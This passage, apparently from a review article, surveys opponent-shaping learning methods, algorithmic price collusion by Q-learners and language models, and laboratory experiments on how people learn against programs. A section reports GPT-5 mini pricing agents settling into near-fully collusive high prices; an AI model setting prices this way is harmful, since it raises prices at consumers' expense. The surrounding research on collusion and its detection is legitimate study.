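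$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

A LOLA agent assumes that player 2 is a naive learner about to take the step $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, and tries to maximise its payoff after that step. If the step is small,

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

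The last term is what the agent gains from the opponent's step. The agent can influence that step, because the opponent's gradient depends on $\theta^1$. Foerster and colleagues substitute the formula for $\Delta\theta^2$ and differentiate with respect to $\theta^1$, treating $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ in the last term as fixed. The result is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \alpha\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

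The extra term is how much the agent would gain from a change in the opponent's strategy, multiplied by how much the agent can cause that change.

In matching pennies, suppose Even shows heads with probability $p$ and Odd with probability $q$, and neither reacts to earlier rounds. Even's payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ and Odd's is the negative of that. A naive Even moves $p$ in proportion to $2(2q-1)$, while a LOLA Even moves it in proportion to

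$$2(2q-1) - 8\eta(2p-1).$$

If Odd plays heads half the time and Even plays heads 80% of the time, the first term is zero and a naive Even doesn't change its strategy. The extra term moves a LOLA Even back towards one half, because Odd's next learning step would otherwise exploit the bias. In 50 simulated runs with strategies that could react to the previous round, pairs of LOLA agents reached the equilibrium 98.8% of the time, compared with 0% for pairs of naive learners.

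The prisoner's dilemma in these simulations gives each player −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Without memory, LOLA would make no difference. If the players cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$, player 1's payoff is $-2-p+2q$, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 whatever the other does. Neither player can change the other's incentive, so LOLA's extra term is zero. But a player who remembers the previous round can make its cooperation depend on the opponent's, which gives the opponent a reason to cooperate.

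With one round of memory, two naive learners earned −1.98 per round on average, and two LOLA agents earned −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, 81% of the time. When LOLA played a naive learner, LOLA earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54, so both did better than if both had defected.

This version of LOLA requires the opponent's payoffs and current strategy. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the strategy from the opponent's actions. They used the Coin Game, in which a player scores a point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. Pairs of LOLA agents with access to each other's strategies picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for pairs that estimated them.

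### Shaping without a model of the opponent

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and treats every opponent as naive, even another LOLA agent. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) proposed M-FOS to avoid both problems. M-FOS uses no formula for how the opponent learns. It picks a strategy, plays a whole episode of the game with it, and picks another after the opponent has updated. It is trained to pick strategies that raise its total payoff over 100 such episodes, so it can use strategic teaching across episodes.

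The table gives each row player's average payoff against each column player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.52 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −0.73 | −1.01 |

M-FOS earns more than the −1 from mutual cooperation against both other learners, and those learners each earn less than the −2 they could have guaranteed by always defecting. Foerster and colleagues had found that an agent gained nothing by anticipating LOLA's updates, but they warned that a broader search might find a way to exploit LOLA.

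But whether M-FOS exploits LOLA depends on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues used two training methods and reported the better result for each pairing. With a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variants, M-FOS scored −0.73 against LOLA's −2.09. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the two scored −1.03 and −1.02, almost exactly the score for mutual cooperation.

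M-FOS has no opponent model, but it still uses information about its opponent. In the matrix games, it receives the opponent's entire strategy after every episode, and it trains beforehand against the kind of learner it will face. It has to rely on past play only in the Coin Game.

### Extortion and crashes

In 2012, Press and Dyson discovered extortion strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. These strategies link the two players' payoffs so that, for example, the extortioner always gains three times as much over mutual defection as the opponent does, yet the opponent still does best by cooperating. Lu and colleagues trained the learning algorithm M-FOS against an opponent that always plays a best reply to M-FOS's next strategy. M-FOS learned a strategy close to extortion on its own and earned −0.71 per round.

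Ordinary extortion cannot push an opponent below −2, so M-FOS instead plays tit-for-tat until a naive learner cooperates, and then switches back and forth between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection. This exploits the learner's slow adaptation, since it changes its strategy only a little at a time and keeps cooperating for a while after cooperation has stopped benefiting it.

Two shapers can also hurt each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Going straight against a driver who swerves scores 1, and a crash scores −100 for each driver. LOLA usually starts going straight after a single update, to teach the opponent to swerve. This works against most learners, but two LOLA agents average −85.96 each. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as "arrogant" because its updates assume that it can shape the opponent without adapting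 in return. The COLA method tries to correct this assumption. According to *LOQA* (2024), a related method called POLA corrects LOLA's sensitivity to how the programmer writes down the strategy.

*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) points out that M-FOS commonly exploits its opponents if it trains against naive learners, but learns to reciprocate if it trains against copies of itself. Lu and colleagues got it to reciprocate by starting with naive opponents and gradually replacing them with copies. The final strategies were mostly tit-for-tat.

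### Newer shaping methods

Later methods try to shape opponents with less computation or less information. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced SHAPER, which simplifies M-FOS into a single neural network with memory. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the approach to language models.

Advantage Alignment, a method from 2025, replaces LOLA's second derivatives with a simpler calculation. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the player's average play in that situation. If $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the two players' advantages in round $t$, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) has player 1 learn, in a two-player game, from

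$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

where it would otherwise learn from $A^1_t$ alone. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If earlier rounds went well for player 1, the sum is positive and it favours actions that also benefit player 2. If they went badly, it favours actions that hurt player 2. The formula thus builds reciprocity into learning.

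*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method that uses a computer to search for an update rule. DUOS trains a neural network to adjust an agent's strategy after each match to raise the agent's lifetime payoff. Once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own payoff matrix and the play it has observed, without access to the opponent's payoffs, strategy or learning rule.

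Over 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS led a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS using its final strategy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. So the way DUOS changed its strategy over time caused the high cooperation in the original games. Against copies of itself, DUOS ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds.

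DUOS ranked first overall in a five-game tournament against other shapers and naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, it had the highest average payoff even though it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings, because mutual cooperation pays more than narrowly beating an opponent when both payoffs are low. In Chicken, it repeatedly crashed into M-FOS and SHAPER, which kept going straight, possibly because both had trained only against naive learners. The ranking depends partly on which opponents each method trained with. A version of M-FOS trained against copies of itself cooperated with its copies even more than DUOS did, but it was not in the tournament.

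### Q-learners that set prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied whether much simpler agents could learn to keep prices high. Each seller in their simulated market uses Q-learning, with recent prices as the state, and all sellers set their prices at the same time. Each unit costs the same to produce. Demand follows a logit formula, so a seller loses customers gradually as it raises its price. The possible prices run from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level.

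Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, measure the outcome of such simulations with a collusion index based on Calvano and colleagues' work:

$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{r - r_N}{r_M - r_N}.$$

Here $r$ is the sellers' average profit, $r_N$ their profit in the equilibrium of the stage game, and $r_M$ their profit if they set prices together as a monopoly. The index is 0% under full competition and 100% under full collusion.

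The Q-learners consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Calvano and colleagues concluded that punishment kept prices high. After one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

According to Luo and colleagues, two Q-learners needed around 1.5 million rounds to converge, which would take about 43 years if they changed prices every 15 minutes. Learning is slow partly because each Q-learner has to estimate so many attractions. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, there are 225 combinations of last round's prices. For each combination, a Q-learner estimates a separate attraction for each of the 15 prices it could choose next, which makes 3,375 in total. Each round updates only one of them, and the other seller's behaviour keeps changing in the meantime.

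### Punishment or incomplete learning

Prices can also stay high because the pricing algorithms have not learned enough. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

Spurious collusion can arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Suppose two Q-learners with no memory of past prices choose between a high price, A, and a low price, B. Early on, both happened to try B together, so each has an attraction of 0.2 for B. Both now choose A and have an attraction of 0.5 for it. A seller who switched to B would earn 0.8, but at a learning rate of 0.1, one trial raises B's attraction only to 0.26. If the other seller keeps choosing A, B's attraction takes seven trials to exceed A's. If the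 sellers stop experimenting before then, prices stay high, although neither seller can punish the other.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, acknowledge that pricing algorithms sometimes settle on high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design. They focus on how often, and in what way, the algorithms explore. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, during an exchange with Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, that algorithms which explore at random do learn genuine collusion. They said that the algorithms Asker, Fershtman and Pakes used explored mechanically. But random exploration does not always produce high prices. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learners that experiment often enough show no collusion.

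Recent simulations have found high prices both with and without punishment. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more advanced reinforcement learner that can set any price instead of choosing from a list. In 36% of simulations, the sellers had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. Where punishment did not support high prices, undercutting would typically have raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) also found reward and punishment among neural-network sellers.

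By contrast, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that only estimate demand from past sales and then set the price that looks best. The sellers experiment independently, but their prices still become correlated, which keeps prices high without any threats. Luo and colleagues searched their trained Q-learners for credible threats, meaning punishments that would be in the punisher's interest to carry out, and found none.

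The evidence supports genuine collusion in some settings, but not as a general explanation for high prices. The difference between genuine and spurious collusion may not matter to consumers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy or learning algorithm produces them. The difference does matter for collusion tests, because a test that looks for punishment would miss spurious collusion.

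### When the algorithms differ

Most of these simulations give every seller the same algorithm with the same settings. A real seller could switch to a different algorithm, and would have good reason to if it earned more. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a test in which a slower Q-learner faced a deep Q-network, which estimates attractions with a neural network. The network exploited the Q-learner, and the two did not collude. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which more robust or commonly used algorithms outperformed the ones that collude. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* also notes that there is little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices.

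Luo and colleagues therefore asked whether sellers would still collude if each chose its algorithm in its own interest and had only about three months to profit from it. They first trained pairs of Q-learners in 500 simulated markets, which produced 1,000 pricing strategies. They sorted these by how well each strategy did with its training partner and how well it did against an opponent who plays a best reply to it.

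The prisoner's dilemma shows why a seller would care about both measures. Always cooperating and playing tit-for-tat do equally well with a cooperative partner. But an opponent's best reply is to defect against a player who always cooperates and to cooperate with one who plays tit-for-tat. Luo and colleagues call strategies that score highly on both "robustly colluding."

Each simulated seller then chose a type of strategy and a learning rate for adapting it during play. There were ten combinations, including one that started from random values. The researchers drew sample strategies, played them against each other for 10,000 rounds, and looked for Nash equilibria in the table of resulting profits. Sellers who expected each other to choose well could still end up colluding. When both had a unit cost of 1, one equilibrium was for both to use fast-adapting strategies that collude but can be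 exploited, which gave a collusion index of about 70%. In another, they mixed these with robustly colluding strategies, and the index was about 50%.

Q-learners that had trained together reached over 80% with little or no adaptation. Among sellers, this pattern could be a sign of earlier coordination. Learners that started from random values reached about 65% against each other, but most trained strategies exploited them.

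The study also tested upper-confidence-bound learners, bandit algorithms that add a bonus to the average payoff of rarely tried actions and then choose the action with the highest total. They colluded more than the Q-learners overall, but an opponent playing a best reply could often exploit them. A Q-learner starting from random values was a best reply to most of them, although trained Q-learners exploited upper-confidence-bound learners.

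For language models, a strategy consisted of a prompt and a record of earlier play. Luo and colleagues tested six strategies for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, in a game with four possible prices and 50 rounds. Two strategies formed equilibria with profits close to those under full collusion. One included a record of play against tit-for-tat, and the other included a record of play against a robustly colluding Q-learner. An agent with no record charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices. The agent that had played tit-for-tat could sometimes restore cooperation after a long period of low prices by repeatedly trying high prices, but most of the others never returned to cooperation once it broke down.

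These are equilibria only among the strategies on offer. A seller with another algorithm to choose from might do better by leaving them.

### Horizon, symmetry and tuning

The simulations cover very different lengths of time. The last column assumes one price change every 15 minutes:

| Simulation | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues: Q-learners starting from scratch | About 1.5 million | 43 years |
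| Frick: more advanced learners starting from scratch | Up to 50,000 | 17 months |
| Earlier studies: trained Q-learners that meet new partners | About 40,000 until collusion returns | 14 months |
| Luo and colleagues: trained Q-learners that adapt during play | 10,000 | 3½ months |
| Luo and colleagues: language models | 50 | Half a day |

Trained agents that collude quickly still need long training, which takes place before they enter the market. Luo and colleagues put no limit or cost on this training, and they trained each agent with the same production costs it would have later. Even with these advantages, collusion among the Q-learners weakened over shorter horizons. A real seller would have to simulate its market accurately enough for the training to carry over.

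Symmetry between the sellers also matters, but how much depends on whether they can choose their strategies. Calvano and colleagues found a collusion index of 75.9% even when one seller's costs were twice the other's, but both sellers used the same algorithm with the same settings. In Luo and colleagues' study, where sellers chose their strategies, a much smaller difference, with unit costs of 1 and 0.8, ended collusion. The low-cost seller could win customers without its rival's cooperation, so it preferred a competitive strategy that hardly adapted. The high-cost seller's best option was to choose strategies that were hard to exploit.

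The results also changed with smaller adjustments. When Luo and colleagues lowered both sellers' costs from 1 to 0.8, the equilibrium in which neither seller mixes strategies shifted to less collusive strategies, although a mixed equilibrium with collusion remained. Lower starting attractions, which make each seller more pessimistic about how far the other will cooperate, also reduced collusion. The learning rate mattered less, since collusion survived when the researchers offered a finer range of rates.

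Results from shaping methods can be hard to reproduce. Before their tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of every competing method using its original settings. They couldn't do so for Advantage Alignment and LOQA, so they excluded both.

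## Laboratory experiments with people

In most laboratory studies of learning in games, people play one game for many rounds, usually for money, and researchers then look for the learning rule that best predicts their choices. In others, people play against a program whose learning rule the researchers chose, so the researchers can see directly which rules people manage to exploit.

### Reinforcement, beliefs or both

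Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, gathered every experiment they could find in which people played at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and added a new experiment. They predicted play in each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. Even a one-parameter reinforcement rule predicted play better than equilibrium did.

Erev and Roth conceded that the predictions improved if they added forgetting and experimentation to the rule, or if they allowed players more rationality, as in smoothed fictitious play. Their results are therefore good evidence against equilibrium, but much weaker evidence that people ignore forgone payoffs. The comparison also depends on which games are included, because equilibrium predicted play much worse in some experimenters' games than in others'.

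Another limitation is that the rule had to predict only how often people chose each action. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, describe a version of Erev and Roth's method. For each set of parameter values, they simulated 500 pairs of players over 200 rounds, then kept the values that best matched people's frequencies in each block of 20 rounds. A rule can match these frequencies without predicting anyone's next move. If every participant strictly alternated heads and tails, a simulated coin-tosser would fit their frequencies almost perfectly but predict only half of their choices.

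Camerer and Ho tested their hybrid rule, EWA, on three sets of experimental data. Reinforcement and belief learning are special cases of EWA, so EWA always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as they do. Camerer and Ho therefore estimated the parameters on part of the data and predicted the rest. They generally rejected both special cases in favour of EWA. People seemed to retain 80% to 100% of their old attractions from one round to the next. Camerer and Ho acknowledged that belief models did better in some constant-sum games, where the players divide a fixed total.

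*Learning with repeated-game strategies* (Ioannou and Romero, 2014) reports that critics also objected that EWA had too many free parameters. The self-tuning version was a response to this criticism.

### Asking people what they expect

Belief-based rules had a disadvantage in these contests. Researchers could see the payoffs that a reinforcement rule needs, but they had to guess people's beliefs from the opponent's past actions. Nyarko and Schotter (2000), in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, instead asked participants for their beliefs before every round. Their game was:

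| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

In equilibrium, both players choose Green 40% of the time. If the row player believes that the opponent will choose Green with probability 0.7, Green has an expected payoff of 5.1 and Red 3.6. The stated-belief model calculates expected payoffs from the belief the participant wrote down and converts them into choice probabilities with the logit formula.

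Nyarko and Schotter paid participants for accurate forecasts under a quadratic scoring rule, which rewards honesty. In a simple version, someone who states a probability $q$ that the opponent will choose Green receives $1-(1-q)^2$ if the opponent does and $1-q^2$ otherwise. If the person's true belief is $p$, the expected reward changes with $q$ at a rate of $2(p-q)$, so it is highest when $q=p$.

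In the main experiment, 28 students each played 60 rounds with the same partner. For every student and round, Nyarko and Schotter compared the predicted probability of Red with the actual choice, counting Red as 1 and Green as 0, and averaged the squared errors. They did the same for changes from one round to the next:

| Model | Error in choices | Error in changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.255 |
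| EWA | 0.198 | 0.477 |
| Fictitious play with fitted memory | 0.206 | 0.436 |
| Ordinary fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.512 |
| Reinforcement | 0.247 | 0.527 |

A model that always predicted 50% would have an error of 0.25 in the first column, so the reinforcement rule was barely better than tossing a coin. That model would also never predict a change, so its error in the second column would be the share of rounds in which the student switched. The students switched often, and the reinforcement rule did not predict when they would.

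The stated-belief model predicted choices better than EWA on both measures for 22 of the 28 students, and better than reinforcement for 20. When another 28 students met a random opponent in each round, it did better than EWA for 17 and better than reinforcement for 23. Its accuracy varied a lot between individuals in the main experiment, where one student's beliefs predicted all 60 choices with no measurable error, but three others' predicted almost nothing, with errors above 0.24.

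The belief-based approach lost its advantage over EWA when it did not use the stated beliefs. Fictitious play with fitted memory beat EWA on both measures for only 5 of the 28 students, although it beat reinforcement for 25. Nyarko and Schotter's results therefore do not contradict Camerer and Ho's finding that EWA usually predicts better when both rules use only the history of play.

Stating a belief might change how someone plays, so Nyarko and Schotter had 26 students play without stating any. The other models fitted this group about as well as they fitted the main group, which suggests that asking for beliefs did not change play much. This control cannot test the stated-belief model, because these students stated no beliefs.

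The model also has an important advantage over the other models, because it uses new information that the player gives just before the choice it predicts. It can show that people often respond to their expectations, but not where those expectations come from. Nyarko and Schotter acknowledge this and conclude that people form beliefs in a more complicated way than by giving older rounds less weight.

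Shachat and Swarthout suggest why the other rules did so badly on changes. The rules they estimated from human play had long memories, so one more round hardly affected their choice probabilities. People's stated beliefs, by contrast, swing widely from round to round.

### Teaching other players

A person may also be choosing among plans for the whole repeated game, such as tit-for-tat. The rules above do poorly in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, where players can gain by cooperating. Ioannou and Romero note that Camerer and Ho saw this limitation of EWA. In experiments where people played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games, Ioannou and Romero found that learning rules predicted choices much better if they updated the attractions of such plans rather than of single actions. The best of these rules was self-tuning EWA.

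Strategic teaching is another reason to look beyond the next round. Camerer and colleagues fitted their model of adaptive and sophisticated players to number-guessing games and to the lending game described earlier. The model described and predicted play better than EWA alone. In the lending game, it also predicted play better than a version of the standard theory of reputation, in which lenders try to work out whether the borrower is an honest type.

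Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005), in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, extended the test to 28 experimental sessions of lending and entry games. In an entry game, a firm faces a series of possible competitors and may fight early ones at a loss to discourage later ones. The model treats some of the competitors or lenders as self-tuning EWA learners. The firm or borrower, who stays for the whole game, may be short-sighted or may plan ahead and teach. They estimated that most of the firms and borrowers were sophisticated. The competitors and lenders became more sophisticated with experience.

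Long-term players in these games have a clear reason to teach, because each lender or competitor sees what happened to the previous ones. The estimates do not show that most people would teach when the benefit is harder to see.

### People against fixed and learning programs

Shachat and Swarthout review experiments in which people faced an opponent with a fixed mixed strategy. In one, published in 1962, the experimenter played the equilibrium mix for 100 rounds and then, without telling the participants, switched to choosing each action half the time. Participants chose the best reply about 20% of the time immediately after the switch and about 70% of the time by the end of the next 100 rounds. The best reply was also the action they would play more often in equilibrium, so the change may not have been entirely a response to the opponent.

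A 1972 experiment avoided this problem by making the best reply an action that participants would rarely play in equilibrium. Participants chose it slightly more than half the time at first and slowly moved towards 75% over 200 rounds. In Shachat and Swarthout's own earlier experiment, people began to move towards the best reply only if the program's mix was more than 15 percent away from equilibrium, but many then played it every time.

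People also beat deterministic learners. In a 1967 experiment, participants earned well above the equilibrium payoff against a program using fictitious play, and even more when it considered only the last five rounds. As in the theoretical examples, a short memory does not protect a learner that never randomises from exploitation.

Shachat and Swarthout (2008) tested people against two learning programs, reinforcement and EWA, both of which randomise. They estimated the programs' parameters from earlier games between people. When a person played one action too often, the program reliably moved towards its best reply, even after deviations too small for people to notice, but it moved too little to gain much from them. In six combinations of game role and program, the programs never earned significantly more than people in the same role, and people earned significantly more in two. Shachat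 and Swarthout attributed these two results mainly to the programs' randomness, not to people's skilful play.

These experiments used games with only a mixed equilibrium, where it is hard to gain much from a learner that randomises. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) instead used a market in which a player can gain by committing to a large output. Two sellers each choose a quantity, every unit costs 1 to produce, and the price is 109 minus the total quantity, but never below zero. In equilibrium, both produce 36 and earn 1,296.

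More than 600 people played 40 rounds against one of five programs. They knew that they were facing a computer but did not know its rule. Most played over the internet for a place on a public high-score list, while a smaller group played in a laboratory for money. The programs were:

- **Best reply**: Cournot's rule, with some noise.
- **Fictitious play**: the ordinary version, with some noise.
- **Imitation**: the quantity that earned the most in the previous round, with some noise.
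- **Reinforcement**: a version of Roth and Erev's rule that also credits quantities close to the one it chose.
- **Trial and error**: a change of 4 units each round, in the same direction as before if profit has just risen and in the opposite direction if it has fallen. With a probability of 20%, it moves the wrong way.

People exploited every program except imitation. The difference is easy to see if both sellers start at 36 and the person then switches to 54. Without noise, the next rounds go as follows:

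| Round after the switch | Quantity of best-reply program | Person's profit | Quantity of imitating program | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 972 | 36 | 972 |
| 2 | 27 | 1,458 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 1,458 | 54 | 0 |

A person who raises output against the best-reply program gives up 324 in profit in the first round, then gains 162 in every later round. The imitator instead copies the person's larger quantity because the person earned more, and this drives the price down to the cost of production. Cutting output to 27 would not help either, because the imitator would then earn 1,620 to the person's 1,215 and keep its quantity unchanged.

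Participants quickly learned to exploit the best-reply and trial-and-error programs, usually by producing a large quantity and waiting for the program to reduce its own. A few found more profitable methods. Repeating the quantities 108, 70, 54 and 42 in that order, for instance, would earn an average of 1,520 per round against the best-reply program without noise. The person loses 108 in the first round, but the large quantity makes the program produce nothing in the next round, when the person earns 2,660.

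People earned the most against reinforcement learning, but they needed luck, and their profits varied widely. Imitation earned more on average than its human opponents, but it did so by making the market so competitive that both sides earned very little or lost money. A seller who wanted high profits might therefore not choose it.

Participants were much more aggressive against the programs than people were against each other in a similar experiment. The results show that people can teach a learning opponent, but the results may overstate how aggressively people play against other people.

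An experiment with rock–paper–scissors shows how complicated a rule people can recognise. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, analyse its results for 218 people, who each played 300 rounds against one of seven programs. Each program followed a pattern 90% of the time, so someone who knew the pattern could win about nine rounds in ten:

| What the program's move depended on | People's win rate |
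|---|---|
| Its own or the person's last move (four programs) | 58% to 67% |
| Whether it had just won, lost or tied (two programs) | 41% and 40% |
| Its last result and how it had last changed its move (one program) | 34%, about the same as chance |

One of the four simplest programs followed Cournot's rule, playing the move that would have beaten the person's last move. One of the two programs in the middle row repeated its move after a win and changed it after a loss or tie, like a crude payoff-based learner. It was as predictable as the Cournot program to anyone who knew its rule, but people found it much harder to exploit. Theoretical exploitability assumes that the opponent knows the rule, which people may never discover.

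### A game that favours one role

The experiments so far mostly ask how people learn, or what they can exploit. Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, studied whether more sophisticated learning pays. They designed a game in which both players earn the same in equilibrium, but the most tempting action is a good guide for only one of them. The following example is not their payoff table, but it has the properties they describe:

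| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: a | 0, 100 | 50, 0 |
| Player 1: b | 100, 0 | 0, 50 |

In equilibrium, Player 1 plays action *a* one-third of the time, Player 2 plays action *A* one-third of the time, and each earns an average of 33.3 points per round. Player 1's highest payoff comes from *b*, which Player 1 should usually choose, but Player 2's highest payoff comes from *A*, which Player 2 should usually avoid.

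When describing their method, Griessinger and colleagues give the equilibrium probability that Player 2 chooses A as two-thirds. The correct figure must be one-third, because Player 2 chose A in less than half of the rounds, which they describe as too often.

They first simulated the game with Q-learning, fictitious play and the influence model. Every combination of rules played 100 games of 100 rounds. When both players used the same rule, Player 1 earned more. Player 2 needed a much more sophisticated rule than Player 1's to earn more. In the same simulations, neither role had such an advantage in matching pennies, but one did in the inspection game.

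When both players used the influence model, increasing the weight on the opponent's reaction moved Player 1 closer to equilibrium, raised Player 1's earnings, and widened Player 1's lead. The benefits for Player 2 were smaller and less consistent. Raising the payoffs of each player's tempting action increased Player 1's advantage.

Next, 64 students in Lyon played the game in pairs. Each played 100 rounds against one person and 100 against another. After every round, the screen showed the full payoff table and both players' choices, which made it easy for the students to learn from more than their own payoffs.

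| Frequency | Equilibrium | First opponent | Second opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a | 33% | 40% | 39% |
| Player 2 plays A | 33% | 48% | 45% |

Player 1 consistently won more points, and only 15% of the people in Player 2's role beat their opponent. Those who stayed closer to equilibrium lost by a smaller margin but did not earn more themselves. In the example game, for example, if the players choose independently at the frequencies they used against their first opponent, Player 1 earns 39.3 points per round and Player 2 earns 34.8. If Player 2 reduces its use of A to one-third of rounds, both earn 33.3. Player 2 then earns 1.5 fewer points per round, and Player 1 earns 6 fewer.

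The influence model best fitted the choices of most participants. A simpler rule fitted better for nearly a third, and that rule was plain reinforcement for fewer than 10% of participants. EWA and a version of fictitious play that detects patterns did not improve on the influence model, but an extended version of the influence model did.

Griessinger and colleagues measured each person's sophistication by how much better the influence model, or its extended version, fitted their choices than the reinforcement model did. More sophisticated Players 2 stayed closer to equilibrium (a correlation of −0.65 with their distance from it) and lost by less. They did not earn more in total, but their opponents earned less. Player 1's sophistication barely correlated with how close Player 1 stayed to equilibrium (−0.04), but it did correlate with a larger lead over the opponent (0.44).

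These correlations do not prove that sophistication caused the better results, because Griessinger and colleagues used the same choices to calculate both a person's sophistication and their distance from equilibrium. Someone who played A less often for another reason might still look more sophisticated.

In a third, more controlled experiment, 76 students in Trento each played 100 rounds against fictitious play and 100 against the influence model, in random order. They knew their opponent was a program that adapted to their choices. The programs used the average parameter values that best fitted the people in Lyon. Player 1 again earned more than Player 2. People in Player 1's role earned more, and played closer to equilibrium, against fictitious play than against the influence model. For people in Player 2's role, the choice of program made no detectable difference.

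Because the researchers chose which program each person faced, this experiment is better evidence that an opponent's sophistication affects play. It also shows that a player's role can matter more than the opponent's learning rule. Testing only Players 2 would have suggested that fictitious play and the influence model were equally strong opponents.

### Evidence from the brain

Choices alone may not show whether someone is thinking about the opponent's beliefs or using a simpler rule with similar results, so Hampton and colleagues scanned players' brains during the inspection game. According to Griessinger and colleagues, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the posterior superior temporal sulcus, towards the back, matched the influence model's calculations more closely than those of fictitious play or reinforcement.

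The medial prefrontal cortex was also more active in employees than in employers when people changed their action, compared with when they repeated it. Griessinger and colleagues link this to the employee's greater influence over the employer, which also appeared in their simulations of the inspection game.

This supports the view that people calculate something like the opponent's reaction, because the brain measurements are separate from the choices. But a correlation does not show that a person needs the brain area for that calculation. The study by Hsieh and colleagues, described earlier for its computerised employer, reports that people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex could still reason about an opponent's beliefs.

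### What a best fit shows about reasoning

A best-fitting rule predicts a person's choices better than the other rules the researchers tried, but the person may not have used it to choose. In matching pennies, for example, the influence model's adjustment for the opponent's reaction makes a player less likely to repeat their last action. Someone who just avoids repeating their last action would therefore behave somewhat like an influence learner without thinking about the opponent.

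This is a realistic possibility, since people who try to produce a random sequence tend to switch too often. In Griessinger and colleagues' experiment, Players 2 who scored higher on sophistication also alternated more. The alternative models they name do not include a simple habit of switching. Unlike someone with such a habit, an influence learner reacts more strongly to its own action when it thinks the opponent did not expect it.

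The best fit can also depend on the role and the opponent. When Griessinger and colleagues compared people's play against the two programs, 84% of Players 2 stayed in the same sophistication category (low or high), but only 57% of Players 1 did. With two categories, 57% is close to what chance would produce.

A person's sophistication in the repeated game also did not match their strategic reasoning in games they played only once. Among Players 1, those who were more sophisticated in the first block of rounds did better on tests of reasoning and planning, but this relation did not hold in the second block. Among Players 2, it did not hold in either block, although the two groups had similar test scores. People may be able to reason about an opponent's beliefs but show little sign of it in a role where doing so earns nothing extra.

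## Experiments with language-model agents

In each round of a repeated game, a program sends the language-model agent a prompt with the rules and the results so far, and the agent replies with its next action. Nobody has programmed attractions or an updating formula into the model, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour which family of learner it resembles.

A language-model agent can adapt to an opponent in two ways. Within a conversation, it adapts using the history in its prompt. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt, stay fixed, so it starts afresh in the next conversation. Further training changes the weights. This takes far more rounds, but the effect carries over to later games.

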